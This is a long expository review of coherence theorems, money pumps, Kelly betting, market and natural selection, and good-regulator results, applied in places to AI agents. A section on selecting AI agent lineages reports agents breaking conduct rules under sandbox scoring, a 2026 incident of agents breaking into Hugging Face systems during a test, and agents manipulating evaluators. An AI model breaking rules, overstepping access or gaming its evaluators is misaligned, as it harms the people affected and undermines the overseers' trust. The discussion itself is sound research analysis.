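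Petersen explains why this need not complete the agent's preferences with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but both plans were open to it at the start. For agents that do not know which choices lie ahead, he proves (in the case without chance events) that no completion occurs unless new options appear. If they do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much completion can occur. One objection in the discussion of the post was that the proposal only moves the restriction to the moment when the agent picks its plan. Whether that matters depends on the purpose. An observer who sees the agent follow a single plan may well be able to explain its behaviour with one utility function, even though the agent could equally have followed a plan that requires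 a different one.

### Wentworth's committee and its contract

*Why Subagents?* gives a different account of how an agent can have incomplete preferences without losing anything. Wentworth imagines a two-member committee choosing a pizza, where any change needs both members' agreement. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will accept a pizza with both, but it will not swap pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse, so it prefers whichever it already has. Wentworth shows that a committee whose members each maximise their own utility can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. He suggests that committees might therefore describe people and markets better than single utility functions do.

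The unanimity rule blocks the trade from A-plus to B and so prevents the loss described above. But it fails when the offers come in a different order. If the committee holds A and can swap it for B and then B for A-plus, one member vetoes the first swap, and the committee keeps A.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell accept a related objection, which they credit to a colleague called Nate, and withdraw the earlier conclusion. Their example has two people, John and David, who share a pizza. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

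| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes changing from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes changing from anchovy to pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability, with the probabilities chosen so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same. This would replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both of them want.

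To illustrate the possible gain, suppose that on 40 evenings they have mushroom and can change only to anchovy, and on 20 evenings they have anchovy and can change only to pepperoni. Without a contract they refuse every offer, and each has a total utility of 100. Suppose instead that David gives up his veto, and John gives up his if a coin flipped at signing lands heads. They can then expect an average of 20 evenings with each topping and a total utility of 120 each. Whichever way the coin lands, a single utility function can describe their joint choices from then on, because pepperoni now ranks above both other toppings.

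Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this type do imply a dominated strategy and that a system has an incentive to complete them. They present the argument as a sketch and list several weak points. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They also need the same beliefs about which offers will come, and the value of holding a topping may change as opportunities run out.

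Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, not from the incomplete preferences. An agent that can foresee the whole sequence will accept B to reach A-plus, so it needs no contract. An agent that cannot foresee it will not notice that it has missed A-plus, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley suggested that the argument then reduces to a claim about a far-sighted designer who sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

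That remaining claim is still interesting for a theory of selection, because an optimiser can act as the designer. Natural selection and gradient descent respond to accumulated gains and losses that the agent never notices, although they have no foresight. They can favour completed preferences only if some offers are more frequent than others, as another of Thornley's examples shows. Suppose that an agent with no preference between A and B chooses A with probability *p*. Half the time, choosing B leads to an improved A, and the other half, choosing A leads to an improved B. The probability of missing an improvement is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever *p* is. If the frequencies are 60% and 40% instead, an agent that always chooses B reduces the probability to 0.4, but it also gives up every outcome that begins with A. The environment thus determines whether there is any pressure to complete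 the preferences, and in which direction.

Contracts also require a way to compensate the loser. If two castaways know that a rescue boat will have room for only one, neither can gain from an agreement that leaves him on the island.

Some replies to *There are no coherence theorems* focused on its title. Critics preferred a looser definition, under which a coherence theorem is any result showing that agents who avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour must have a certain property. One argued that, by Thornley's standard, doubts about the assumptions of Arrow's impossibility theorem would show that there are no impossibility theorems about voting. Thornley answered that people can define the term as they like, but the coherence argument still needs a theorem that connects dominance to expected utility. Thornley seems right about this. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether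 real agents will have complete preferences. This matters in practice because Thornley hopes to build AI systems that have no preference about when they are shut down, and so neither resist nor seek shutdown.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah's objection applies even if all the axioms hold. As AI Impacts restates it, any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, because we can choose the utility function to fit. For any policy, we can define a utility function over whole histories that awards one point for every step up to the first departure from that policy. Following the policy then gives the highest possible total.

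The robot that alternately polishes and strips a floor scores 4 on its own function over four steps, while a better-behaved robot that polishes once and then rests scores 1. A machine that twitches at random for an hour also maximises a function of this kind, one that rewards exactly those twitches. If such functions are allowed, the conclusion of the coherence argument is true of every agent and so rules out no behaviour. It does not imply that the agent has goals in the ordinary sense or wants more resources.

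The same argument can show that an agent caught in the money pump has not wasted its money. If the agent cares about the history of its trades and likes having gone round the circle, it has spent three dollars on something it wanted, like the traveller who flew to Paris.

The theorem has content only if we restrict what the utility function can depend on. For example, we could require that it depend only on what the agent holds at the end. Going round the circle is then a pure loss, and no permitted utility function justifies the robot stripping its own polish. But the restriction itself needs justification. Many people care about keeping promises, which depends on the past as well as the final state, so a utility function over final states alone can't represent everything an agent might value.

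A defender can answer that training supplies the restriction. Many AI systems learn in environments where they are scored on outcomes, and a policy that goes around in circles will score poorly there, even if the agent "likes" circles. Similarly, if some pupils in a school's stock-market game only want the prices to show funny numbers, they will pass up easy profits, and no theorem can show that they are irrational by their own standards. But they will soon run out of play money, and prices will then depend on the pupils who trade for profit.

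This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the argument. The pupils who go broke have done badly on the performance metric, play money, but they have not followed a strategy that is dominated according to their own preferences. The restriction on utility functions now comes from the metric used for selection. AI Impacts defends a modest version of this position, in which coherence arguments make some kinds of behaviour more probable without ruling any out. Selection is one way this could happen.

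### Preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the stated preferences of large language models fit a utility function. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also reversed the order of the options, so that a habit of picking the first one would look like indifference rather than a real preference.

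They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies around an average from one answer to the next. The probability that the language model chooses *x* over *y* is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where μ and σ² are the average and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is about 84%.

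Larger language models gave more decisive answers, which this statistical model fitted better. They also had fewer cyclic preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random answers would have produced cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. On open-ended questions, the largest chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

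The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers are close to transitive. The evidence for completeness is much weaker, because the instructions did not let a model answer that it could not compare two outcomes. A good statistical fit does not exclude preferential gaps either. Let A and A-plus have average utilities of 0 and 1, each with a variance of 0.05, and let B have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 25. The fitted model then predicts that A-plus will beat A 99.9% of the time, but that A will beat B 46% of the time and A-plus will beat B 54% of the time. This is how an agent with a gap would answer if it picked at random whenever it could not compare the options.

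The forced choice also matters for the most striking result of Mazeika and colleagues' study, an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the values language models express can change with small differences in how a question is presented. In a case study of the same comparison, the apparent ranking of nationalities largely disappeared when the model could give a neutral answer. This suggests that some of the fitted utilities describe what a model does when it is forced to choose, though it does not account for the low rate of cycles.

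Even if the coherence is real, it is weak evidence for the mechanism in the money-pump argument. In that mechanism, models lose something by choosing inconsistently, and training removes the tendency as a result. *Utility Engineering* used hypothetical questions, and the models lost nothing if their choices formed a cycle. The coherence has at least two simpler explanations. People broadly agree that curing a disease is better than losing a wallet, so a model that imitates human writing more accurately will also rank outcomes more consistently. Developers also commonly train chat models with a reward model that gives each answer a single number, which teaches them something close to a single ranking.

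The improvement with size does not distinguish between these explanations, because larger models are also better at imitation. A more direct test would be to train two copies of one model in a trading game, penalising only one copy for cyclic trades, and then compare how consistently the copies answer questions unrelated to trading.

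## Repeated selection and long-run growth

Coherence theorems identify strategies that are worse than others, but they do not model a process that removes those strategies. Other theorems model such a process, in which traders who lose money have less to invest in the next round, or organisms or AI systems that fail leave fewer copies. These theorems' predictions depend on how gains build up from one round to the next, as repeated bets on a biased coin show.

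### The Kelly criterion

A bettor chooses a fraction *f* and stakes that fraction of her current wealth on every toss of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. She wins an amount equal to her stake on heads and loses the stake on tails, so heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* and tails multiplies it by 1 − *f*.

In a long series, about 60% of the tosses are heads, so the average growth in the natural logarithm of her wealth approaches

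g(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*) per toss.

The slope of this function is 0.6/(1 + *f*) − 0.4/(1 − *f*), which is zero when 0.6(1 − *f*) = 0.4(1 + *f*), or *f* = 0.2. At a stake of 20%, the growth rate is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, she has about 7.5 times her original wealth. By the law of large numbers, she will eventually have more than anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction on the same tosses, and will stay ahead from then on.

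To maximise expected wealth, she would instead stake everything, because each toss multiplies expected wealth by 0.6(1 + *f*) + 0.4(1 − *f*) = 1 + 0.2*f*. After 20 tosses, her expected wealth would be 38 times what she started with, compared with 2.2 times if she staked 20%. But that average comes entirely from the chance, about one in 27,000, that all 20 tosses are heads, which would make her a million times richer. Otherwise she has nothing, and ruin becomes almost certain as the tosses continue. Even a 40% stake, which raises expected wealth by 8% per toss, has a growth rate of about −0.002, so her wealth shrinks towards zero in the long run.

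John Kelly published the rule in 1956, in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. For an even-money bet with a probability *p* of winning, where *p* is at least one half, the stake is 2*p* − 1. One of his examples is a gambler who already knows the results of a series of baseball games. He can't lose, so he stakes everything and doubles his capital with each bet. Kelly used the logarithm because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets" (quoted in *The Kelly Criterion*, a set of online notes), not because gamblers value money logarithmically. Logarithmic utility here comes from the way wealth accumulates, rather than from an agent's preferences as in the coherence theorems. Bettors who follow the rule by accident do as well as those who have worked it out.

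### What "selecting for wealth" can mean

Kelly also imagined a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. With the same coin, he gains an average of 20 cents per dollar staked. His gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should stake the whole dollar every week.

If we keep or discard bettors according to their wealth, the stake we favour therefore depends on the rest of the procedure:

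| Procedure | Stake it favours |
|---|---|
| Reinvest everything and compare wealth after very many tosses | 20% |
| Bet a weekly allowance and set the winnings aside | All of the allowance |
| Compare average wealth across a large group after one toss each | Everything |
| Keep only the richest of 1,000 bettors after five tosses each | Everything |
| Toss separate coins and share out the group's money after every round | Everything |

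In the five-toss contest, an all-in bettor has a 7.8% chance of ending with 32 times her original wealth, while a bettor who stakes a fifth of her wealth each round can reach at most 2.5 times. If half of the 1,000 bettors go all in and each has her own coin, one of them is almost certain to win. Sharing the money also helps all-in bettors, because their luck averages out within the group. A large group's wealth grows by 20% per round if its members stake everything, compared with 4% if they stake a fifth.

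### When accurate traders end up with the wealth

The coin paid fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on who has money. According to the market selection hypothesis, traders with accurate beliefs gradually take wealth from the others until prices reflect those beliefs. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) work through a simple case in which either A or B happens in each period. For each event, an asset pays one unit if it happens and nothing otherwise. The traders have logarithmic utility, save the same share of their wealth and never change their beliefs.

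Each trader then divides her savings between the two assets in proportion to the probabilities she assigns. This is Kelly's rule in another form. Someone who puts 60% of her wealth on heads and 40% on tails, at even odds, ends up with 1.2 or 0.8 times her original wealth, just as if she had staked 20% on heads. The price of each asset is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose the true probability of A is 0.6. Anna believes this, while Ben believes it is 0.8. They start with equal wealth, so the price of the A asset starts at 0.7. The ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's is multiplied by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 when A happens and by 0.4/0.2 = 2 when B happens. On average, the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.6 ln 0.75 + 0.4 ln 2 ≈ 0.105 per period. If A happens in 60 of the first 100 periods, Anna ends up with about 35,000 times as much wealth as Ben, and the price is almost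 exactly 0.6.

If a statistician gave Anna's and Ben's hypotheses equal prior probability and updated by Bayes' rule, then after each update her probabilities for the hypotheses would match Anna's and Ben's shares of wealth, and her forecast would match the price. In this sense Blume and Easley call the market a Bayesian learner, even though no trader in it learns.

The figure 0.105 is the *relative entropy* (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true probabilities and Ben's. It measures how inaccurate his beliefs are and is zero only if they are correct. Blume and Easley give each trader a *survival index*, the logarithm of her discount factor minus the relative entropy of her beliefs. Her discount factor is the weight she gives to consumption one period later, and it measures her patience. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning her consumption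 tends to zero.

Patience can therefore make up for error. A trader with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of about −0.051. A trader who believes A has probability 0.7 but has a discount factor of 0.99 has an index of about −0.033. The more patient trader ends up with all the wealth, and the price stays wrong forever. Prices also stay wrong if nobody's beliefs are correct. If two equally patient traders believe the probability is 0.5 and 0.8, the one who believes 0.5 ends up with all the wealth. If two traders have the same index, the price may never settle. When the true probability is 0.5 and they believe it is 0.3 and 0.7, the logarithm of their wealth ratio is a symmetric random walk, so each repeatedly comes to hold nearly all the wealth.

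Sandroni (2000) showed that the survivors' beliefs converge to the truth when discount factors are equal and markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis to any allocation of consumption in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In these allocations, survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

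The assumptions of *The Market Organism* exclude the all-in bettor, so this result does not contradict her ruin. Every trader's utility function must be strictly concave, and the value of a little extra consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, so nobody risks ending up with nothing. The economy's total resources must also stay within fixed bounds. The conclusions still hold if the upper bound grows slowly, but may fail if it grows too quickly.

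Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets, accurate traders may not take over, and attitudes to risk can affect who survives. Selection can correct a false belief only if acting on it costs the trader money. If the only asset is a savings account that pays everyone the same interest, a trader who wrongly expects hard times cannot lose money by betting on them, but he may save more because of his mistake. If he keeps 97% of his wealth each period and an accurate trader keeps 95%, his wealth relative to hers will grow about eightfold over 100 periods.

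### Do organisms maximise fitness?

Biologists often say that natural selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their fitness. In *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, Grafen (2002) points out that population genetics did not support this claim, and tries to derive it.

He starts with an equation by George Price. In its simplest form, the change in the average frequency of a gene variant equals the covariance, across individuals, between carrying the variant and relative reproductive success. For example, suppose half of a population carry a variant and leave three successful gametes (eggs or sperm that end up in offspring) each, while the other half leave one each. Relative success is 1.5 for carriers and 0.5 for the rest, so the covariance is 0.25 and the variant's share rises from 50% to 75%.

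This is only bookkeeping, because it doesn't say what causes success. Grafen adds a model in which an organism's traits, its surroundings and chance determine its number of gametes. For each such model he constructs an optimisation problem, in which an imaginary decision-maker picks the best traits from a given set. The quantity to maximise is the expected number of successful gametes relative to the population average. He then proves four links between the two:

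- If every individual behaves optimally, expected gene frequencies do not change, and no other option in the set would spread.
- If all individuals are equally far from optimal, expected gene frequencies do not change either, but a better option would spread if it appeared.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, the expected change in every gene frequency equals its covariance with the quantity to be maximised.
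- If expected gene frequencies are not changing and no other option would spread, every individual behaves optimally.

The proofs assume that generations do not overlap and that offspring inherit traits exactly, without mutation. One individual's traits must not affect another's success, which excludes social behaviour and any trait whose value depends on how common it is. Individuals may differ in their traits, but they must all face the same distribution of luck and local conditions. The population must also be infinite, or all its members must have the same traits; otherwise, different individuals may face different optimisation problems.

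Grafen calls the results "in some ways weak" and gives two examples. In the first, some individuals in a population have two copies of gene A and the rest have two copies of gene B. Both types are optimal, but the mixed type AB is not. Gene frequencies stay constant, but mating between the two types produces AB offspring, so the next generation is no longer optimal. In the second, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do best, and gene frequencies are at equilibrium even though many people have a worse combination. The fourth link does not apply here because a new variant that gave every carrier the advantages of a single copy would spread.

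Price had criticised an earlier theorem by Ronald Fisher for covering only the part of the change in fitness that comes directly from gene frequencies. Grafen's theorems have the same restriction. He defends it by arguing that the part they cover improves design, while the rest of evolution is essentially not constructive. This reasonably explains why organisms look designed, but it means giving up the claim that populations reach an optimum and stay there.

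Another difficulty is that the quantity in Grafen's theorems, like expected wealth, is an average over a single round, while gains multiply from round to round. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, and nearly all plants in a population leave five offspring in a wet year and one in a dry year. A rare variant leaves two in either kind of year. Its relative success is 0.4 in wet years and 2 in dry ones, an average of 1.2. Its expected share therefore rises by about 20% in one generation, which makes it fitter by Grafen's measure. But over one wet and one dry year, its numbers relative to the common type change by a factor of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so in the long run it almost certainly disappears.

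### Copying AI agents by their results

In *Alignment by Socialization* (draft, November 2026), Brennan, Lo and Zhao apply the mathematics of long-run growth to AI agents. A *lineage* is all the copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice between completing its task and following a conflicting rule of conduct, for example when deciding whether to send someone a sensitive document. People then reward one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took this action produces *m* new copies, and the others produce none.

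If people reward the task action with probability *p* and a share *f* of the copies take it, the lineage's long-run growth rate is ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*). This is largest when *f* = *p*. For example, if people reward the task action 80% of the time, the lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule. With *m* = 2, it then grows by about 21% per generation.

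An individual copy would do better by always completing the task, which earns a reward with probability 80%, compared with 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% under this division. But if every copy did that, the whole lineage would die out the first time people rewarded conduct, which takes five generations on average. Dividing the copies ensures that some always survive.

The result changes in a sandbox, a test setting where an automated scorer checks only whether each copy completed the task. Suppose two lineages start with 100 copies each, and *m* is 2. The lineage that always completes the task doubles every generation and has 102,400 copies after ten. The other, in which 80% of copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, grows by a factor of 1.6 each generation and has about 11,000. Then people start using both. The first time people reward conduct, the larger lineage loses all its copies, while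 the smaller one keeps the 20% that followed the rule, which produce about 4,400 new copies.

Brennan and colleagues relate this to an incident in the summer of 2026, when about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a capability test. The theorem would be relevant to the incident if success at the test alone had determined which behaviour was copied. They acknowledge that the evidence does not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

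They also ask how an agent could arrive at the right division. A policy that gives fixed weights to the task and to the rule will break the rule whenever the task is valuable enough, even if people never want it broken. Another policy counts how often people have rewarded each action in each situation and divides its copies accordingly. This policy converges to the best division, and selection can produce the same average behaviour without any learning. If many lineages with different fixed divisions compete, and their initial distribution has a suitable form, their average division changes just as the counting policy does. As in the market, selection here is equivalent to Bayes' rule.

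Later training in a sandbox can undo what the counting policy has learned. After 1,000 cases in which people rewarded only conduct, half of the copies break the rule after 1,000 sandbox cases, but an evaluator who checks one randomly chosen copy per case will more likely than not see a violation within 37. With 100 earlier cases instead, half of the copies break the rule after 100 sandbox cases, and the evaluator will more likely than not see a violation within 12.

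The experiments used small neural networks in an artificial environment with 144 situations. Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward, while others learned to repeat their own rewarded actions. A prediction network that kept training on its whole history came very close to the best division. After about 21 sandbox cases per situation, its rate of breaking rules that people never wanted broken was 12%. That rate was above 97% for prediction networks that trained only on the newest case, after three or four sandbox cases per situation. The networks that repeated rewarded actions moved towards always taking whichever action people rewarded more often, which is best for an individual copy but fatal for a lineage under the theorem's assumptions. The theorem therefore cannot predict the outcome of training from rewards alone, even in this toy environment. The authors propose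 an experiment with a language model but have not carried it out.

### Shared luck and total failure

The 80 to 20 division depends on two strong assumptions, which Brennan and colleagues relax in an appendix. One is that the same action is right for every copy. If a separate user judges each copy, luck averages out across a large lineage, and always completing the task is best. The best share for the task is 88% if all copies share one judgement in half of the generations and are judged separately in the rest, and 97% if they share one in only a tenth of the generations.

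The other assumption is that a wrong choice leaves no copies. If breaking the rule instead leaves a tenth of the usual number, the best share of copies completing the task rises from 80% to 89%. If it leaves a fifth, the lineage grows fastest when every copy always completes the task, even though it loses 80% of its potential offspring whenever people reward conduct. Designers of a selection process who want some copies to follow the rule may therefore need more than occasional heavy penalties. If refusing a rewarded task only halves the number of copies, while breaking the rule still leaves none, every copy should follow the rule unless people reward the task more than half the time.

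The theorem also assumes an infinitely large lineage, so exactly 80% of the copies complete the task. If there are only ten copies and they choose independently, there is a 10.7% chance that all ten complete it, and a single reward for conduct would then still wipe out the lineage.

### What the metric leaves out

These results bear on DragonGod's claim that two optimisation processes are interchangeable if they share an objective, a set of possible designs and the same optimisation power. Suppose two operators delete every copy that fails and duplicate every copy that succeeds, and completing the task is the right choice 80% of the time. The first operator applies a single judgement to all copies, and the second judges each copy separately. The possible designs and the way each copy is scored are the same, but the first process favours completing the task 80% of the time and the second favours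 always completing it. The claim can be rescued by taking the objective to be the lineage's growth rate, which differs between the two processes, but we can write down that objective only if we already know whether copies are judged together or separately and what happens to those that fail.

The favoured policy must also be available to the process and be passed on reliably. If the only lineages are one that sends 50% of its copies to the task and one that sends 95%, the second will take over, because its growth rate is closer to the best possible. The population will then stay at 95% unless mutation or learning introduces a better policy.

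The theorems about growth describe what happens in the limit, so the number of rounds also matters. A bettor who stakes 20% will almost certainly eventually overtake one who stakes 10% on the same tosses, but after 100 tosses she is still behind about three times in ten. An optimiser that stops early may therefore keep the policy with the slower growth rate.

Finally, the selection process must not change in response to the agents. Grafen assumes that no organism affects another's success, and Brennan and colleagues assume that agents cannot influence which action earns a reward. The second assumption excludes agents that manipulate their evaluators and so can score well on the metric without doing the task or following the rule.

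## Regulation, control and the need for a model

Researchers in cybernetics and control theory have asked what an agent has to know, whereas the theorems about bets, markets and fitness concern how it chooses. They usually study a *regulator*, a system that acts to keep some quantity steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Engineers often build a model of a system before they design a regulator for it, and several theorems are supposed to show that a successful regulator must contain such a model.

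### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They hoped to found a "theoretical neurology", in which the brain has to form models of its surroundings because it regulates its owner's survival. Their theorem is much more modest than their title. It involves three variables:

- S is the state of the system, and each state has a fixed probability.
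- R is the regulator's action. The regulator sees S and may choose its action partly at random.
- Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine.

A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of Z. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits, where the sum is over the probabilities *p* of the outcomes, and is zero when one outcome is certain. The theorem is that the *simplest* optimal regulator's action is a function of the state, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way.

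Suppose cold and mild days are equally likely, and the regulator can turn a heater on or leave it off. On a cold day the room reaches 20°C with the heater on and 12°C with it off. On a mild day it reaches 28°C with the heater on and 20°C with it off. One regulator leaves the heater off on mild days and tosses a coin on cold ones. The room is then at 20°C with probability 3/4 and at 12°C with probability 1/4, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days instead, the room is always at 20°C and the entropy is zero.

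The proof generalises this step. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it can reduce the entropy by always producing the one that is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are therefore not models in their sense, but they say that these are all unnecessarily complex, and the word "simplest" excludes them.

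### Perfect regulation without knowledge

A "model" here is only a mapping from states to actions, and a constant mapping qualifies. Suppose a cooling unit at full power holds a cellar at 12°C in any weather. A regulator that always runs the unit at full power achieves zero entropy and is as simple as possible. It meets every condition of the theorem, yet its action carries no information about the weather.

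Low entropy doesn't imply a good result either. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats an example by Daniel Scholten, in which a thermostat reliably brings a room to 350°F (about 177°C). The thermostat counts as a good regulator because the temperature hardly varies.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every successful regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. An observer first chooses a set of acceptable situations, each a state of the agent paired with a state of its environment. The agent is a good regulator if, within this set, there is a group of situations that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. For each internal state of the agent, the observer can list the environmental states that occur with it in this group and treat the list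 as the agent's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new observations.

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how little it may mean to have beliefs under this definition. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, roughly that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay in one. A detective who eliminates suspects also has beliefs in this sense, but they change with the evidence. The theorem shows that an observer can interpret the agent as if it had a model, and Virgo and colleagues stress that this model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent.

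### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) looks for conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Wentworth first makes two smaller changes. The regulator sees data X instead of the state S itself, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator's action then depends only on the *posterior distribution*, the probabilities of the possible states given the data. This is another as-if result, because such a regulator does not have to calculate these probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) likewise concludes that neither the original theorem nor this version shows anything about a regulator's internal structure.

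The main repair, often called the "gooder regulator" theorem, splits the decision into two stages:

1. The regulator receives data X about the state S.
2. It stores some information M about X and loses access to the rest.
3. It receives further information Y, which determines the task.
4. It chooses an action R based on M and Y.
5. The outcome Z depends on S, R and Y, and has some utility.

For example, suppose a caretaker reads one of four weather bulletins in the morning and leaves a note for the evening shift. Bulletins A and B give a 10% chance of rain, C gives 40% and D gives 80%. All four are equally likely and their probabilities are accurate. In the evening, a colleague who has only the note may have to decide whether to cover some chairs. Covering them incurs a loss of 1 and letting them get wet incurs a loss of 2, so covering them is better if the chance of rain exceeds 50%. For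 this task, the note only needs to record whether the bulletin was D.

Now suppose the evening's task might instead be to protect some plants, where covering them also costs 1 but rain would do damage worth 4. Covering the plants is worthwhile if the chance of rain exceeds 25%, so the note must also distinguish C from A and B. No task requires it to distinguish A from B, because they give the same probability. The shortest sufficient note therefore has three versions, one for each posterior. It carries 1.5 bits of information on average, compared with 0.81 bits for the chairs alone and 2 bits for the name of the bulletin.

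Wentworth's theorem generalises this example. It requires the later tasks to be varied enough that, whenever two values of X give different posteriors, at least one task has different best actions for them. An optimal regulator must then store different information for different posteriors. If it also stores as little as possible, it must store the same information for identical posteriors. M is therefore equivalent to the posterior, apart from how it is encoded.

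Both pressures are necessary for this conclusion. Without a penalty on storage, the caretaker could write down the bulletin's name, which would distinguish A from B. Without varied tasks, the note could leave out differences in the chance of rain that don't affect any decision. For example, if a fifth bulletin gave a 60% chance of rain, it could share a note with D, because the best action in each of the two tasks would be the same under either bulletin.

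The note could still be a red, green or blue card, with one colour for each of the three posteriors. Nobody could read a probability from the card without knowing how the evening shift responds to it. The note therefore "contains a model" in a weaker sense than most people have in mind, since it need not include a list of probabilities or a simulation of the weather.

The theorem also assumes much of the agent's structure. There must be a separate store M, everything the agent learns from X must pass through it, and the task must arrive later. From these assumptions, the theorem derives which differences M must preserve. In a discussion of the post, Wentworth suggested treating a neural network's training data as X, its weights as M, a new input as Y and whatever it has to predict as S. But he cautioned that applying the theorem to a particular network would require carefully matching its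 parts to the diagram. Training would also have to find an optimal network and penalise it for storing unnecessary information, which ordinary training does at best approximately.

Nayebi replaces exact optimality with low average regret and identifies the same weakness in the original theorem, which is that a constant policy can be enough when goals concern only the immediate future.

### The internal model principle

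A household thermostat is an awkward example for Conant and Ashby's theorem because it senses the temperature of the room rather than the weather. In the discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation*, Richard Kennaway objected that the theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat, because it responds to the outcome Z and not to the system state S. Others proposed drawing a separate copy of the diagram for each moment, but Kennaway replied that there would still be no arrow from the weather to the thermostat.

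Conant and Ashby considered regulators that respond to errors but regarded them as inferior, because a regulator that acts only after an error has occurred can never remove all variation. In their example, a cow's brain can respond to cooling blood only after the blood has cooled, whereas nerves in the skin detect cold air beforehand.

Control theorists have a more informative result about such regulators. In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the *internal model principle* for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. They asked what a controller needs to bring the error to zero in the long run, despite a disturbance that does not die away.

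Let the error *e* be the room's temperature minus the target, *u* the heat supplied and *d* the steady loss of heat through a draught. Each minute, the error changes from *e* to 0.9*e* + *u* − *d*. Suppose a controller supplies heat in proportion to the error, with *u* = −0.4*e*. If *d* = 1, the error settles where *e* = 0.5*e* − 1, which is two degrees below the target. Doubling the coefficient to 0.8 reduces the shortfall to about 1.1 degrees but can't eliminate it, because this controller supplies heat only while there is an error.

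The usual solution is an *integrator*, which keeps a running total *z* of past errors. Let *u* = −0.4*e* − 0.1*z*. The total stops changing only when *e* = 0, so the system can settle only at the target. It does settle there, with *z* = −10 and a heat supply of 1, which exactly replaces the loss. If the draught doubles, *z* moves to −20 and the error returns to zero.

This also shows why the controller needs an integrator. Once the error is zero, a controller that senses only the error receives no information about the draught, but it must keep supplying the right amount of heat. It must therefore be able to hold any constant output while its input is zero. In this sense it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance, which just keeps a value constant. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular cycle, it would need an oscillator with the same period, as *The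 Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes.

A controller that could measure the draught directly could set *u* = *d* and do without a running total, provided the heater delivered exactly the heat requested. If the heater delivers only 90% of it, a draught of 1 leaves the room one degree too cold with this controller, whereas the controller with the integrator still reaches the target. The principle therefore requires *robustness*, meaning that a single controller must bring the error to zero for every system sufficiently close to the one it was designed for.

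Some condition of this kind is essential. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* points out that a system whose output is always zero, whatever the disturbance, contains nothing that could generate the disturbance. A perfectly insulated room would be an example. Requiring robustness excludes such a room if the nearby systems include rooms with a small leak.

The required model is narrow. According to a summary quoted in *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models* (2023), the regulator must reproduce "the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals", meaning the signals that reach it from outside. The running total doesn't distinguish an open window from a cold wall with the same effect, and the theorem doesn't require the controller to contain a model of the room. The principle also applies only when the error must vanish completely. An ordinary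 on-off thermostat lets the temperature drift between two nearby levels, so it doesn't meet this standard and needs no integrator.

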